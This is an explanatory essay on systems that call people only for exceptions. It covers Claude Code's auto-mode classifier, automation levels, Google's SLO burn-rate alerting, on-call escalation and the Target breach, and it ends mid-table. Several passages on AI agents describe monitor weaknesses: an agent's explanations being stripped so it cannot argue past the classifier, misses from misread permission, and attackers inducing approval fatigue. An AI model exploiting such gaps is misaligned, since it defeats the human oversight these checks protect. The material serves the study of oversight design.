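# Automated systems that call a person only for exceptions: on-call paging, trading controls and AI agents

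## Systems that act on their own and call a person for exceptions

Many automated systems do their ordinary work on their own and call a person only when a measurement crosses a threshold, the value at which the system calls for help, blocks an action or stops. Online shops page an engineer when too many payments fail. Trading firms run software that places orders by itself and warns a trader when one looks too large. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, have begun to work the same way. A system's exception path is the route by which it hands a case to a person. An approval step, by contrast, is a point at which the system may not act until a person agrees.

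In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, a language model named Claude edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the earlier default, under which the tool asked for approval before every file write and every typed system command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a change to that default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, starting August 14, 2026. A second model, a classifier, now sorts risky actions from safe ones before they run and lets the safe ones go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user a question. Claude Code goes back to asking about each action only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

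### In the loop and on the loop

The person in the earlier arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", though the phrase also has a broader meaning. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it wherever people actively take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labeling data. They trace the term to several origins. In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person had to authorize consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses were used to train the model. For oversight, the useful sense is the narrow one, in which the system cannot complete an action until a person has decided.

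A "human on the loop" is a person who watches a system that acts by itself and who can step in. An older engineering term for this job is supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

By then, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had defined finer steps between manual work and full automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which was about the remote control of undersea vehicles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Their scale has ten levels, paraphrased here.

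| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out in full |
| 2 | Helps by listing the options |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
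| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

An approval step is level 5, and a human in the loop, in the narrow sense, is at level 5 or lower. A human on the loop fits level 6 best, or level 7 if the action can still be reversed when the report arrives. An exception path is mostly level 9, because the person hears nothing until a rule inside the system triggers a report. That person is in a much weaker position than someone watching a live display and ready to intervene, although people call both "on the loop".

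The scale describes a system at a given moment better than it describes the system as a whole. Claude Code runs near level 9 until the third block in a row and then drops to level 5. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* records the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance, and adds that they were not meant to in the 1978 report. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is meant to give such guidance. It has four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit later. At a degree in between, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. That design combines the two arrangements, since a threshold selects the case and the action then waits for approval.

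### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers of the early 1990s drew a similar distinction between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals the pilot has set, but it needs the pilot's agreement before it begins the next phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, an early example, would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the flight requires, and does it unless the pilot objects. Flight management computers already worked this way, flying a whole route from their program unless the crew entered a change, most often because air traffic control had altered the descent path.

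A system that calls a person only for exceptions has to decide when to call, because nobody may be watching it. The on-call engineer may be asleep, and a programmer may have left an agent running and gone to lunch. A pilot, by contrast, watches the instruments, notices when something is off and intervenes. Without someone watching, the signal and the threshold have to detect whatever a pilot in that position would have noticed.

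The same researchers liked consent because it kept pilots involved and aware of what the aircraft was about to do. They also worried that pilots would come to give it without much thought, and said nobody yet knew how to prevent this.

### The five parts of an exception path

An exception path needs a signal, a threshold, a call, a person and a means of stopping. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows these parts in Claude Code. The signal is the series of verdicts from the classifier, which uses only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get past the check. The threshold is the count of three or twenty. The call is a message in the session, and the person is whoever started the session. The program has already halted when the message appears, so the user only has to withhold approval to keep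 it stopped.

A fault in any of the five is enough to make the other four ineffective. Old landing-gear warnings are an example of a bad signal. They sounded when the pilot pulled the throttles back with the wheels still up, which was a sensible rule for aircraft that used low power only to land. But jets routinely descend at idle power, so crews got many warnings when they weren't about to land. Designers had to add altitude or some other factor to the rule.

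### What the system does while it waits

Every design also has to specify what the system does while it waits for an answer, and what happens if none comes. It can carry on, slow down or stop.

An online shop with a rising error rate normally pages an engineer and keeps selling, because closing the shop would hurt every customer and the fault hurts only some. When a sensor reports certain engine faults, many modern cars light a warning and reduce engine power, leaving the driver enough to reach a garage. If a script has started Claude Code with no user at the screen, Claude Code cannot ask anybody, so it terminates the process when it reaches the threshold.

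Stopping is often the cautious choice, but only when the machine has a safe state to stop in. Some propeller aircraft carried a device that detected a loss of thrust and turned the failed engine's propeller edge-on to the wind to cut drag. When it worked, it gave critical help just after takeoff, but several accidents followed when it shut down engines that were running properly. Software has milder versions of this problem. A process that stops halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

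When nobody answers a request for approval, the action does not happen, but when nobody answers a page from a system that carries on by default, everything continues, including whatever set off the page. Organizations therefore write an escalation policy, which sets whom the system calls next and after how long. The policy usually runs until somebody sends an acknowledgment, which confirms only that a person has seen the alert.

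### False alarms, misses, precision and recall

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Anthropic published error rates for its classifier, which it tested on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and 52 dangerous actions that it had collected from real sessions. The counts below are calculated from those rates and rounded, assuming that the 10,000 ordinary commands were all harmless.

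| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The 40 harmless actions that the classifier blocked are false alarms, and the 9 dangerous ones that it let through are misses. Recall is the share of real problems that the system catches, here 43 of 52, or 83%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real problem, here 43 of 83, or 52%. (A block in Claude Code goes first to the agent and not to a person, but the counting works the same way for an alert.)

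The system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but nearly half of its alarms in this table are false. The precision figure also depends on the mix of harmless and dangerous actions, which is artificial because Anthropic gathered the dangerous cases separately. If dangerous actions are rarer than 52 in 10,052 in ordinary use, precision is even lower. This effect has overwhelmed many security teams with false alarms.

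Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier is a quick filter instructed to lean toward blocking. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic could accept this trade-off in part because it had already limited the harm of a false alarm by having the agent try another route. Both kinds of error have different consequences for a team whose false alarms wake someone at night.

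### Why designers give up the approval step

Speed and volume are the most obvious reasons to call a person only for exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the system to human speed, which removes much of the reason for automating.

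If a reviewer's attention is limited, the safest system asks for approval of some actions rather than all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical software guards that send risky actions to a human reviewer. One sends five requests, and its reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is clicking "approve" without reading, so a later malicious action is approved too.

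Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

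The test results warrant some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a wrong approval had no consequences for them. People guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic's other figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, is weaker evidence than it seems, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss. The finding that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of single commands is too, to a lesser degree, although people may reject a plan for reasons of taste unrelated to danger.

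*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have converged on agents that pause for approval before consequential actions and resume on an explicit, recorded decision. It also reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it on purpose.

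The first thing designers lose is whatever the person knew that the signal did not include. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what the request meant, and an approval step would at least have let them say whether it covered the overwrite. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

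These systems also leave no one following the work. When the system calls a person after four quiet hours, that person has to work out where things stand under pressure, whereas someone who had approved each step, even lazily, would already have some idea. The person's skills may also have weakened because the automation usually does the work.

### Oversight in name only

Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Oversight is nominal when the person an organization assigns to it cannot in practice change the outcome. This happens if the person lacks any one of information, time, authority or means.

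With AI agents, the person called usually lacks information. The record of a run is long, dense and scattered over several components, and it may be impossible to recover the answer to a simple question such as why the agent chose a certain tool. The person lacks time when the action finishes before anyone competent could understand the alert, even if they answer at once. An engineer lacks authority when they can see that a job should stop but need the agreement of a manager who is asleep. A person can also have information, time and authority but no way to stop the system. Once the pilots had armed the propeller device, it acted independently of them and without warning, so the captain's authority over the aircraft did not help.

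An organization can look for some of this in its own records. The current version of IMDA's framework suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves every case within a second is probably not examining them. A low override rate alone could mean either that reviewers are missing errors or that the system is seldom wrong. To find out which, somebody has to plant a few bad cases and count how many the reviewer catches.

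## How online services decide when to wake an engineer

Every large online service fails some of its requests. For example, a payment may time out and then go through when the customer tries again. The service should wake an engineer if every payment fails, but not for a single timeout like this, so the team that runs it has to choose a threshold in between. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), describes a method for choosing that threshold, which other companies have copied. *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for Splunk's commercial monitoring product, uses Google's numbers unchanged. Google has since rewritten its main book on the subject, *Site Reliability Engineering*, but the new book's resource page still refers readers to the older chapter.

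### Objectives, error budgets and burn rates

The method starts with a service level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests a service should handle properly over some period. An online shop might aim for 99.9% over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, the share of requests that can fail while the shop still meets its target. If the shop receives ten million requests in those 30 days, up to 10,000 can fail.

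The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up that budget. It is the current error rate divided by the error rate the objective allows. When 0.1% of this shop's requests fail, the burn rate is 1 and the budget lasts 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three days. When every request fails, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

Google treats the choice of a target such as 99.9% as a product decision, which engineers negotiate with the service's other stakeholders. No measurement can establish that the target is right, and all the later numbers depend on it. A team that lowers its target from 99.9% to 99% gets ten times the error budget and far fewer pages from the same failures.

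### Why a raw error rate makes a bad threshold

The obvious rule is to page someone whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. A total outage raises the ten-minute average to that level in 0.6 seconds, so the rule catches nearly every problem quickly, but its precision is very poor. Ten minutes at 0.1% uses about 0.02% of the budget, so the rule can fire 144 times a day, every day, and the service would still meet its objective if an engineer ignored every page.

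Averaging over a longer period helps. Google's second design uses a 36-hour average, which covers 5% of 30 days, so the alert fires only after the service has spent 5% of its budget. A total outage still triggers it in 2 minutes and 10 seconds. But because the failures stay in the average, an outage repaired in ten minutes keeps the alert firing for almost another 36 hours. During that time, engineers can't use it to tell whether a second fault has begun.

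Most monitoring tools also let a team require that the error rate stay high for some time, say an hour, before the alert fires. Google advises against this because the alert then takes as long to fire for a total outage as for a trivial fault, and an hour of total outage uses 140% of the error budget. The timer also restarts whenever the error rate drops below the threshold. In one of Google's examples, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and an alert with a ten-minute timer never fires, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

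### Deriving the thresholds

Burn rates get around these problems because the threshold no longer has to equal the objective. The team decides what share of the budget is worth waking someone for and over what window to measure it. The burn rate follows from those two choices:

burn rate = share of budget × length of the period ÷ length of the window

Google first tries an alert that fires when a service uses 5% of its 30-day error budget in one hour. Thirty days are 720 hours, so the threshold is a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 1 = 36, or an error rate of 3.6%. The alert has good precision and catches a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds, but it misses any burn rate below 36. A service with a burn rate of 35 would run out of budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it.

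Google therefore combines several rules. It suggests waking someone when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. The one-hour rule corresponds to a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4, or an error rate of 1.44%. The six-hour rule corresponds to a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6, or an error rate of 0.6%. Slower burns produce a ticket, a task that someone picks up during working hours.

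| Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

Google offers these percentages as starting points and expects them to vary with the service and the number of pages the team already gets. The arithmetic is exact, but the 2% and 5% are judgments that Google supports with worked examples and its own experience, not with counts of how many real incidents such rules caught or missed. *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, from the music streaming company SoundCloud, points readers to the chapter but warns that they are not Google and that copying it blindly could go badly wrong.

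### Two incidents

A rule fires sooner when the fault is worse. If traffic is steady and there were no errors beforehand, the time it takes to fire is the threshold error rate multiplied by the length of the window and divided by the actual error rate.

Say the shop's database goes down and every request fails. The one-hour rule triggers when the error rate averages 1.44% over an hour, which takes about 52 seconds of total failure (1.44% of 3,600 seconds). By then the shop has used 2% of its budget and has 42 minutes left.

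If a faulty update instead breaks 1% of requests, the hourly average climbs to 1% and stays there, so the one-hour rule never fires. The six-hour average reaches 0.6% after 0.6 ÷ 1 × 6 = 3.6 hours. The shop has then used 5% of its budget, and the rest will last another 68 hours. The engineer gets the call much later but has far more time to deal with the fault.

An error rate of 0.5% wouldn't page anyone. It would use up the budget in six days, but the 24-hour rule would open a ticket after 14.4 hours, leaving more than five days to deal with it.

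These times leave out the delay in collecting measurements and delivering the message. That delay hardly matters for a slow fault, but it can add noticeably to the 52 seconds.

Google also requires the error rate over the last five minutes to exceed 1.44%, mainly so that the alert stops soon after a repair. If an engineer repairs a total outage after ten minutes, the hourly average stays above 1.44% for another 59 minutes, because the failures are still inside the one-hour window. The five-minute average falls below the threshold within five minutes of the repair, which stops the alert. The extra condition doesn't delay the page in a total outage, because the five-minute average passes 1.44% after about four seconds, long before the hourly average does.

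One service now has four rules with two windows each, and a total outage can trip several of them, so the monitoring software has to suppress duplicate alerts. Google strongly advises a company that runs a hundred small services not to tune each one separately. It sorts requests into five classes, from critical ones, such as logins, to background functions that users never see, and applies the same alerting settings across all services.

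### Little traffic and extreme objectives

The method is unreliable for services that get few requests. A service with ten requests an hour gets 7,200 in 30 days, and a 99.9% objective allows seven to fail. A single failure makes the hourly error rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the budget. (Google's text gives the burn rate as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100, and only 100 is consistent with its figure of 13.9%.) One failed request therefore pages an engineer immediately, even though it may have had no lasting cause.

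Google offers several remedies, most of which have drawbacks. A team can send artificial requests to the service so that there is more to measure, but these imitate only some of what users do, and they hide the fault if they succeed while real requests fail. The team can pool several small services and measure them together, but then one of them may fail completely without changing the combined measurement much. It can have the customer's app retry failed requests automatically, which also helps the customer. Or it can lower the objective, if one failure does so little harm that nobody needs to be woken.

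Very loose and very strict objectives cause other problems. With a 90% objective, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so a rule that pages someone when 2% is used in an hour can never fire. With a 99.999% objective, a total outage uses the whole 30-day budget in 26 seconds, which is less than the time between measurements in many monitoring systems. A person who answers the page can still limit the damage, but the service has already missed its objective. For objectives this strict, Google advises making a total outage very unlikely. If a team releases each update to 1% of users first, for example, a completely broken update takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

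### Pages and tickets

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* reserves pages for urgent problems that affect users, or are about to, and that the person paged can do something about. The response should also take some thought, because otherwise software could handle it (as AI agents now do for some alerts). Everything else can go in a ticket or needs no alert.

Google's *On-Call* gives examples of how urgency varies. A network outage that is costing the company revenue needs a response within five minutes, and a stuck system for processing customer orders needs one within 30. Failed backups of a database for a product that has not launched yet need only a ticket.

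Email alerts fit neither category well, as Google's Bigtable team found. The team ran a large internal storage service and had set an objective for its average response time. Its monitoring sent emails when the average neared the objective and pages when the average exceeded it. The slowest 5% of requests pulled the average up so often that engineers spent much of their time sorting through alerts. They answered many pages by rote or not at all, and they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the emails and temporarily switched to an easier objective that ignored the slowest quarter of requests. By Google's account, this gave the engineers time to repair the underlying storage problems, which improved the service.

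Google also prefers to page engineers about symptoms, such as failed payments, rather than causes, such as an overloaded database. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, did the same after it moved its servers to Google's cloud. In its old data center, a few lost network packets had reliably meant that a machine was about to fail. That was no longer true in the cloud, so Evernote began paging engineers about problems customers would notice, such as slow responses.

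An alert on a symptom doesn't identify the cause, however. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026), in *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, object that SLO alerts built on ordinary metrics give the engineer no guidance on what to fix, and they recommend building them on detailed records of individual events. This is a fair complaint about the start of the engineer's investigation, but a much weaker argument against the threshold itself, since failed payments are a good reason to wake someone whether or not the cause is known.

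### From the alert to a person

Once a rule fires, paging software has to notify someone. PagerDuty, a widely sold product, opens an incident and immediately notifies the first person on a list, as its *Escalation Policy Basics* explains. If that person doesn't act within the escalation timeout, which is 30 minutes by default, PagerDuty notifies the next one. A team can let an incident's urgency depend on its support hours, according to PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings*, and a responder can change the urgency later.

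PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* describes three levels of escalation that many of the company's customers use. The first is the engineer on call. The second is usually a colleague from the same team. At PagerDuty itself, it is the person who was on call the week before, who still remembers recent events. The third is typically the team's technical leads and perhaps its manager.

The default timeout is too long for a bad outage. In the shop's database failure, the second engineer would get a call after about 31 minutes and the manager after about 61, but the budget runs out after 43. A team can shorten the timeout to as little as one minute, though PagerDuty warns that very short timeouts put more stress on both engineers without making the service more reliable. That is probably right for slow faults. But if the first engineer misses the page during a total outage, the 25 minutes between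 a 5-minute and a 30-minute timeout are more than half of the shop's budget.

The first engineer misses a page fairly often. The software company incident.io analyzed more than 100,000 of its customers' incidents for an undated benchmark report, *Metrics beyond MTTx*. At the median company, 16% to 17% of escalations moved up a level because nobody had responded. The median time from the first alert to the first message from a person was four to five minutes, and nearly twice that overnight. These companies pay for software to manage incidents, so others may well be slower.

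If nobody on the list responds, PagerDuty can go through the list again, up to nine times. After the last round, the incident stays assigned to the last person and the notifications stop, even if the service is still down.

An acknowledgment also stops the notifications, and this is riskier because everyone else assumes that someone is working on the problem. An engineer can acknowledge a page at 3 a.m. and fall asleep again. PagerDuty's acknowledgment timeout reopens the incident after a set period and restarts the notifications, but it is off by default. Splunk's *Auto-resolve and pop-out-of-ack* describes a similar setting for incidents that people forget in the middle of the night or during a larger emergency.

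### What the engineer can do

The service keeps running and failing while all this happens. But the engineer who answers is in a better position than many human overseers. Google usually writes a playbook entry for each alert that explains it and lists possible actions. If a recent update caused the fault, the engineer can restore the previous version. If the fault affects only some of the servers, the engineer can redirect requests to the others, sometimes within seconds. Developers can also build features that the engineer can switch off individually.

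Engineers at Google may also have authority over future changes. Under an example policy from Google Cloud, they block new releases if the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. If the 90-day budget also runs out, they go to the company's executives, who can assign more engineers to the problem.

Some pages reach people who can't fix the problem themselves. Google describes a hypothetical team that handles incoming connections for many services and gets paged when the company's network is congested. Another team runs the network, so the paged engineer can only call that team. The threshold correctly detected that a customer was having trouble, but the page went to the wrong team.

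Even with the right person and the right tools, repairs take much longer than detection. incident.io's benchmark puts the median time to confirm an incident is real at 13 to 20 minutes, depending on company size. In an April survey reported by Carrier Management (2026), almost 60% of organizations said they resolve a critical incident in 30 minutes to two hours on average. If such an incident were a total outage, it would use between 70% and 280% of the 30-day budget for a 99.9% objective. Google's fastest rule fires after 2% of that budget is used. A company that wants shorter outages will therefore gain much more from quicker diagnosis and repair than from a more sensitive threshold.

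### How many pages one person can handle

Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. Google found that an incident takes about six hours of work on average, counting the search for the cause, the repair, the written review and the follow-up fixes, so two of them fill the shift. Because one incident may involve several pages, Google also tries to group related alerts. Most days should have no incidents, because a component that fails daily leaves no room for other incidents.

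incident.io gives a roughly similar figure for the work involved, about eight person-hours for a major incident at mid-sized and large companies, although several people may share those hours.

Google's other reason is that stress pushes people toward quick, habitual responses. If the same alert has gone off three times in a week because of somebody else's system, the engineer will be tempted to blame that system the fourth time without checking. People also skim or ignore pages when they get them frequently, a problem researchers have studied more closely in other fields.

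Overload tends to sustain itself. The hypothetical connections team had a limit of two incidents per shift but regularly got five. Its engineers had time to stop the immediate damage but not to find its cause, and an untraced fault can cause another page the next day.

To prevent this, Google sets a separate budget for pages. A new alert first runs in test mode for about a week, perhaps emailing the engineer who wrote it. The team then uses how often it fired to predict how many pages it would add, and approves or rejects it. So the threshold depends on both how much failure customers will tolerate and how many interruptions the engineers can handle.

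The same reasoning determines the size of the team. Google lets its engineers spend at most a quarter of their time on call. With two people on duty at a time, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers, each on call one week in four. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, gives the same limit of one week a month in *Measuring Success*. Google also requires engineers to be on call at least once or twice every three months, because those who are rarely on call lose touch with the system and discover what they have forgotten only during an incident.

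The expected response time matters to engineers as much as the number of pages. According to Great Circle's *How Often Should Your Engineers Be On Call* (2018), someone with 30 minutes to respond can go out to dinner with a laptop, while someone with five minutes can hardly leave the house. The same article says that engineers at Google typically get about ten pages a week or fewer.

Recent figures from other companies are harder to interpret. In the survey that Carrier Management covered, almost 90% of companies handled up to 50 incidents a month, a range that includes companies with hardly any. Even 50 is well below Google's maximum for a single on-call rotation, which works out at 120 in a 30-day month. Yet nearly 40% of the organizations said that more than a quarter of their on-call engineers showed symptoms of burnout related to incidents. The number of incidents alone may not explain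 this. incident.io found that 23% of pages at the median company arrived during sleeping hours, and that companies received between 11 and 34 alerts for each incident they accepted as real. Some of those alerts were duplicates, so the figures don't translate directly into precision.

The largest companies get too many alerts to page an engineer for most of them. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports on nine days of data from more than 200 systems at one unnamed company. Over 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Many of these alerts recurred daily when nothing was wrong, such as the burst after a scheduled nightly restart. One system had 59,607 active alert rules. Different engineers had written overlapping rules, so one fault could set off several alerts that differed only in a label.

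## Security teams and the cost of too many alerts

Many companies also rely on alerts to catch intruders. Their software watches logins, downloads and network connections, and sends anything suspicious to a security operations center, a team of analysts who decide whether an attack is under way. Junior analysts usually check each alert first and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025). An engineer can see when an online shop is down, but a security analyst often has to investigate an alert to tell whether it is real, partly because intruders try to hide what they are doing.

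### The Target breach

In November 2013, thieves got into the network of Target, a large US retailer, and put software on its cash registers that copied customers' card details. They took about 40 million card numbers, as well as personal information such as addresses on up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, describes how the attack unfolded, based on press reports and expert analyses.

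By November 30, the thieves had infected most of the registers. That day they installed a second program, disguised as a legitimate product, on a server inside Target to carry the stolen data out. A detection tool that Target had bought from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts, and again when the thieves updated the program around midnight on December 2. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The thieves began moving card data out on December 2 and continued for about two weeks, always during business hours, presumably to blend in with other traffic. Target says it learned of the breach only on December 12, when the US Justice Department contacted it.

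Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, that Target's monitoring team in Bangalore received the alert and notified the security team in Minneapolis, which did not react. But in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, someone misjudged the alert rather than failing to read it. Target did not explain in the statement what the team looked at or for how long.

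The alert gave the team little information. It carried the generic label "malware.binary", and two outside experts who had used FireEye's product told the newspaper that analysts seldom get excited about such alerts. They guessed that Target received hundreds of them a day. In the fuller statement that the Star Tribune printed, Target mentioned only a "vast number" of logged events each week, and most logged events never become alerts.

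FireEye's tool could also delete malicious software automatically. Two people who had audited the tool's performance after the breach told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned this function off. The Senate staff repeated the claim from the magazine, so their report doesn't confirm it independently. Banks that sued Target also alleged that it had deliberately disabled a security feature. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014), let their negligence claim go ahead, but at that stage a court has to assume that the allegations are true.

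If Target did turn off automatic deletion, that was a common choice. The two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned it off because the tool sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. With deletion off, Target would have been relying on a person to act on the alert, who had about two days before the data began to leave its network.

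### Why most intrusion alerts are false

Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, and ten of them are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events. Every day it produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or 0.9%. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours of work a day.

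The general formula is:

precision = (attacks × detection rate) ÷ (attacks × detection rate + harmless events × false-alarm rate)

Because harmless events outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

| Attacks detected | Harmless events flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
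| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 3 |

Detecting every attack would barely improve precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. To raise that share to near one half, the company has to cut false alarms a hundredfold.

Axelsson made this argument for a smaller network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. With a rate of 0.001%, that share would rise to 66%, or to 58% if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson expected the problem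 to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while attacks would probably not increase as quickly.

He assumed figures that he considered reasonable, and his calculation treats each event separately. Analysts can improve precision by combining alerts. If two detectors with the error rates in the first row made mistakes independently, about one harmless event a day and eight of the ten attacks would trigger both, for a precision of 89%. Real detectors are rarely independent, since one odd but harmless program can trigger both. Still, two products flagging the same server within a few days, as happened at Target, is much stronger evidence of an attack than either alert alone.

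### A cost rule for the threshold

Low precision doesn't by itself make an alert worthless. A call costs something whether or not the problem is real, and it saves something only if the problem is real and the person can do something about it. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, C the cost of the call and L the loss that the person can avert. On average, the call saves p × L. It is worth making when p × L is greater than C, or:

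p > C ÷ L

Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs $10. With a precision of 0.9%, checking an alert is worthwhile if it prevents more than about $1,120 in losses when the attack is real. Many intrusions cost far more than that, so under the rule this company should check all 1,009 alerts, although 99% are false. Calling somebody at 3 a.m. does more harm than a ten-minute check, through lost sleep and poor work the next day, so the probability of a real attack must be higher to justify the call.

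L is only the part of the loss that the person called can still prevent. At Target, L was greatest before December 2 and fell as the attackers moved card numbers out of the network. If the person cannot stop the system, L is zero and the call is not justified, however high the probability.

Automatic deletion needs a slightly different rule, because deleting a file does damage mainly when the file is harmless. If D is the cost of a wrong deletion, deletion is worthwhile when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × D, which means p > D ÷ (D + L). Suppose a wrong deletion holds up business worth $5,000 and a correct one averts a loss of $100,000. The software should then delete the file if the chance that it is malicious is above 4.8%. So a company can reasonably have a person check alerts when that chance is 0.9% but not let the software delete files at that level. It should let the software delete only files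 that are more likely to be malicious, which is harder if the tool has a single switch for the whole function.

Both rules treat each alert as if it were the only one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyzes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

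### Limited staff and queues

One analyst position staffed around the clock can check 144 alerts a day at ten minutes each. The company with 1,009 alerts would need seven analysts on duty at all hours, or about 30 full-time employees, before allowing for breaks and holidays. If only one analyst is on duty at a time and alerts are opened at random, the company will check an average of 1.3 of the nine true alerts each day.

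When a team is this short of time, checking one alert means leaving another unopened, so $10 greatly understates the cost of a check. The team does best by ranking its alerts by p × L and working down from the top. The threshold is then the p × L of the last alert it has time to check that day. Hiring another analyst lowers the threshold, and adding a detection rule that produces many weak alerts raises it for every other rule.

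Alerts also arrive unevenly. If they come at random and take varying times to check, ten minutes on average, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average wait as

10 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the analyst's time that alerts fill. At 50% the average alert waits ten minutes. At 80% it waits 40 minutes, and at 95% more than three hours. At 100% the backlog grows without limit. A manager who sees an analyst idle for a fifth of the shift may want to add more detection rules, but that idle time is what keeps the wait to 40 minutes. The intruder goes on working during the wait, so L shrinks as well.

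Refineries, power stations and other process plants have norms for how many alarms one operator can handle. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, first published the best-known guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 1999. The guide, usually called EEMUA 191, rates the average number of alarms per operator in normal operation.

| Average alarm rate | Rating in EEMUA 191 |
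|---|---|
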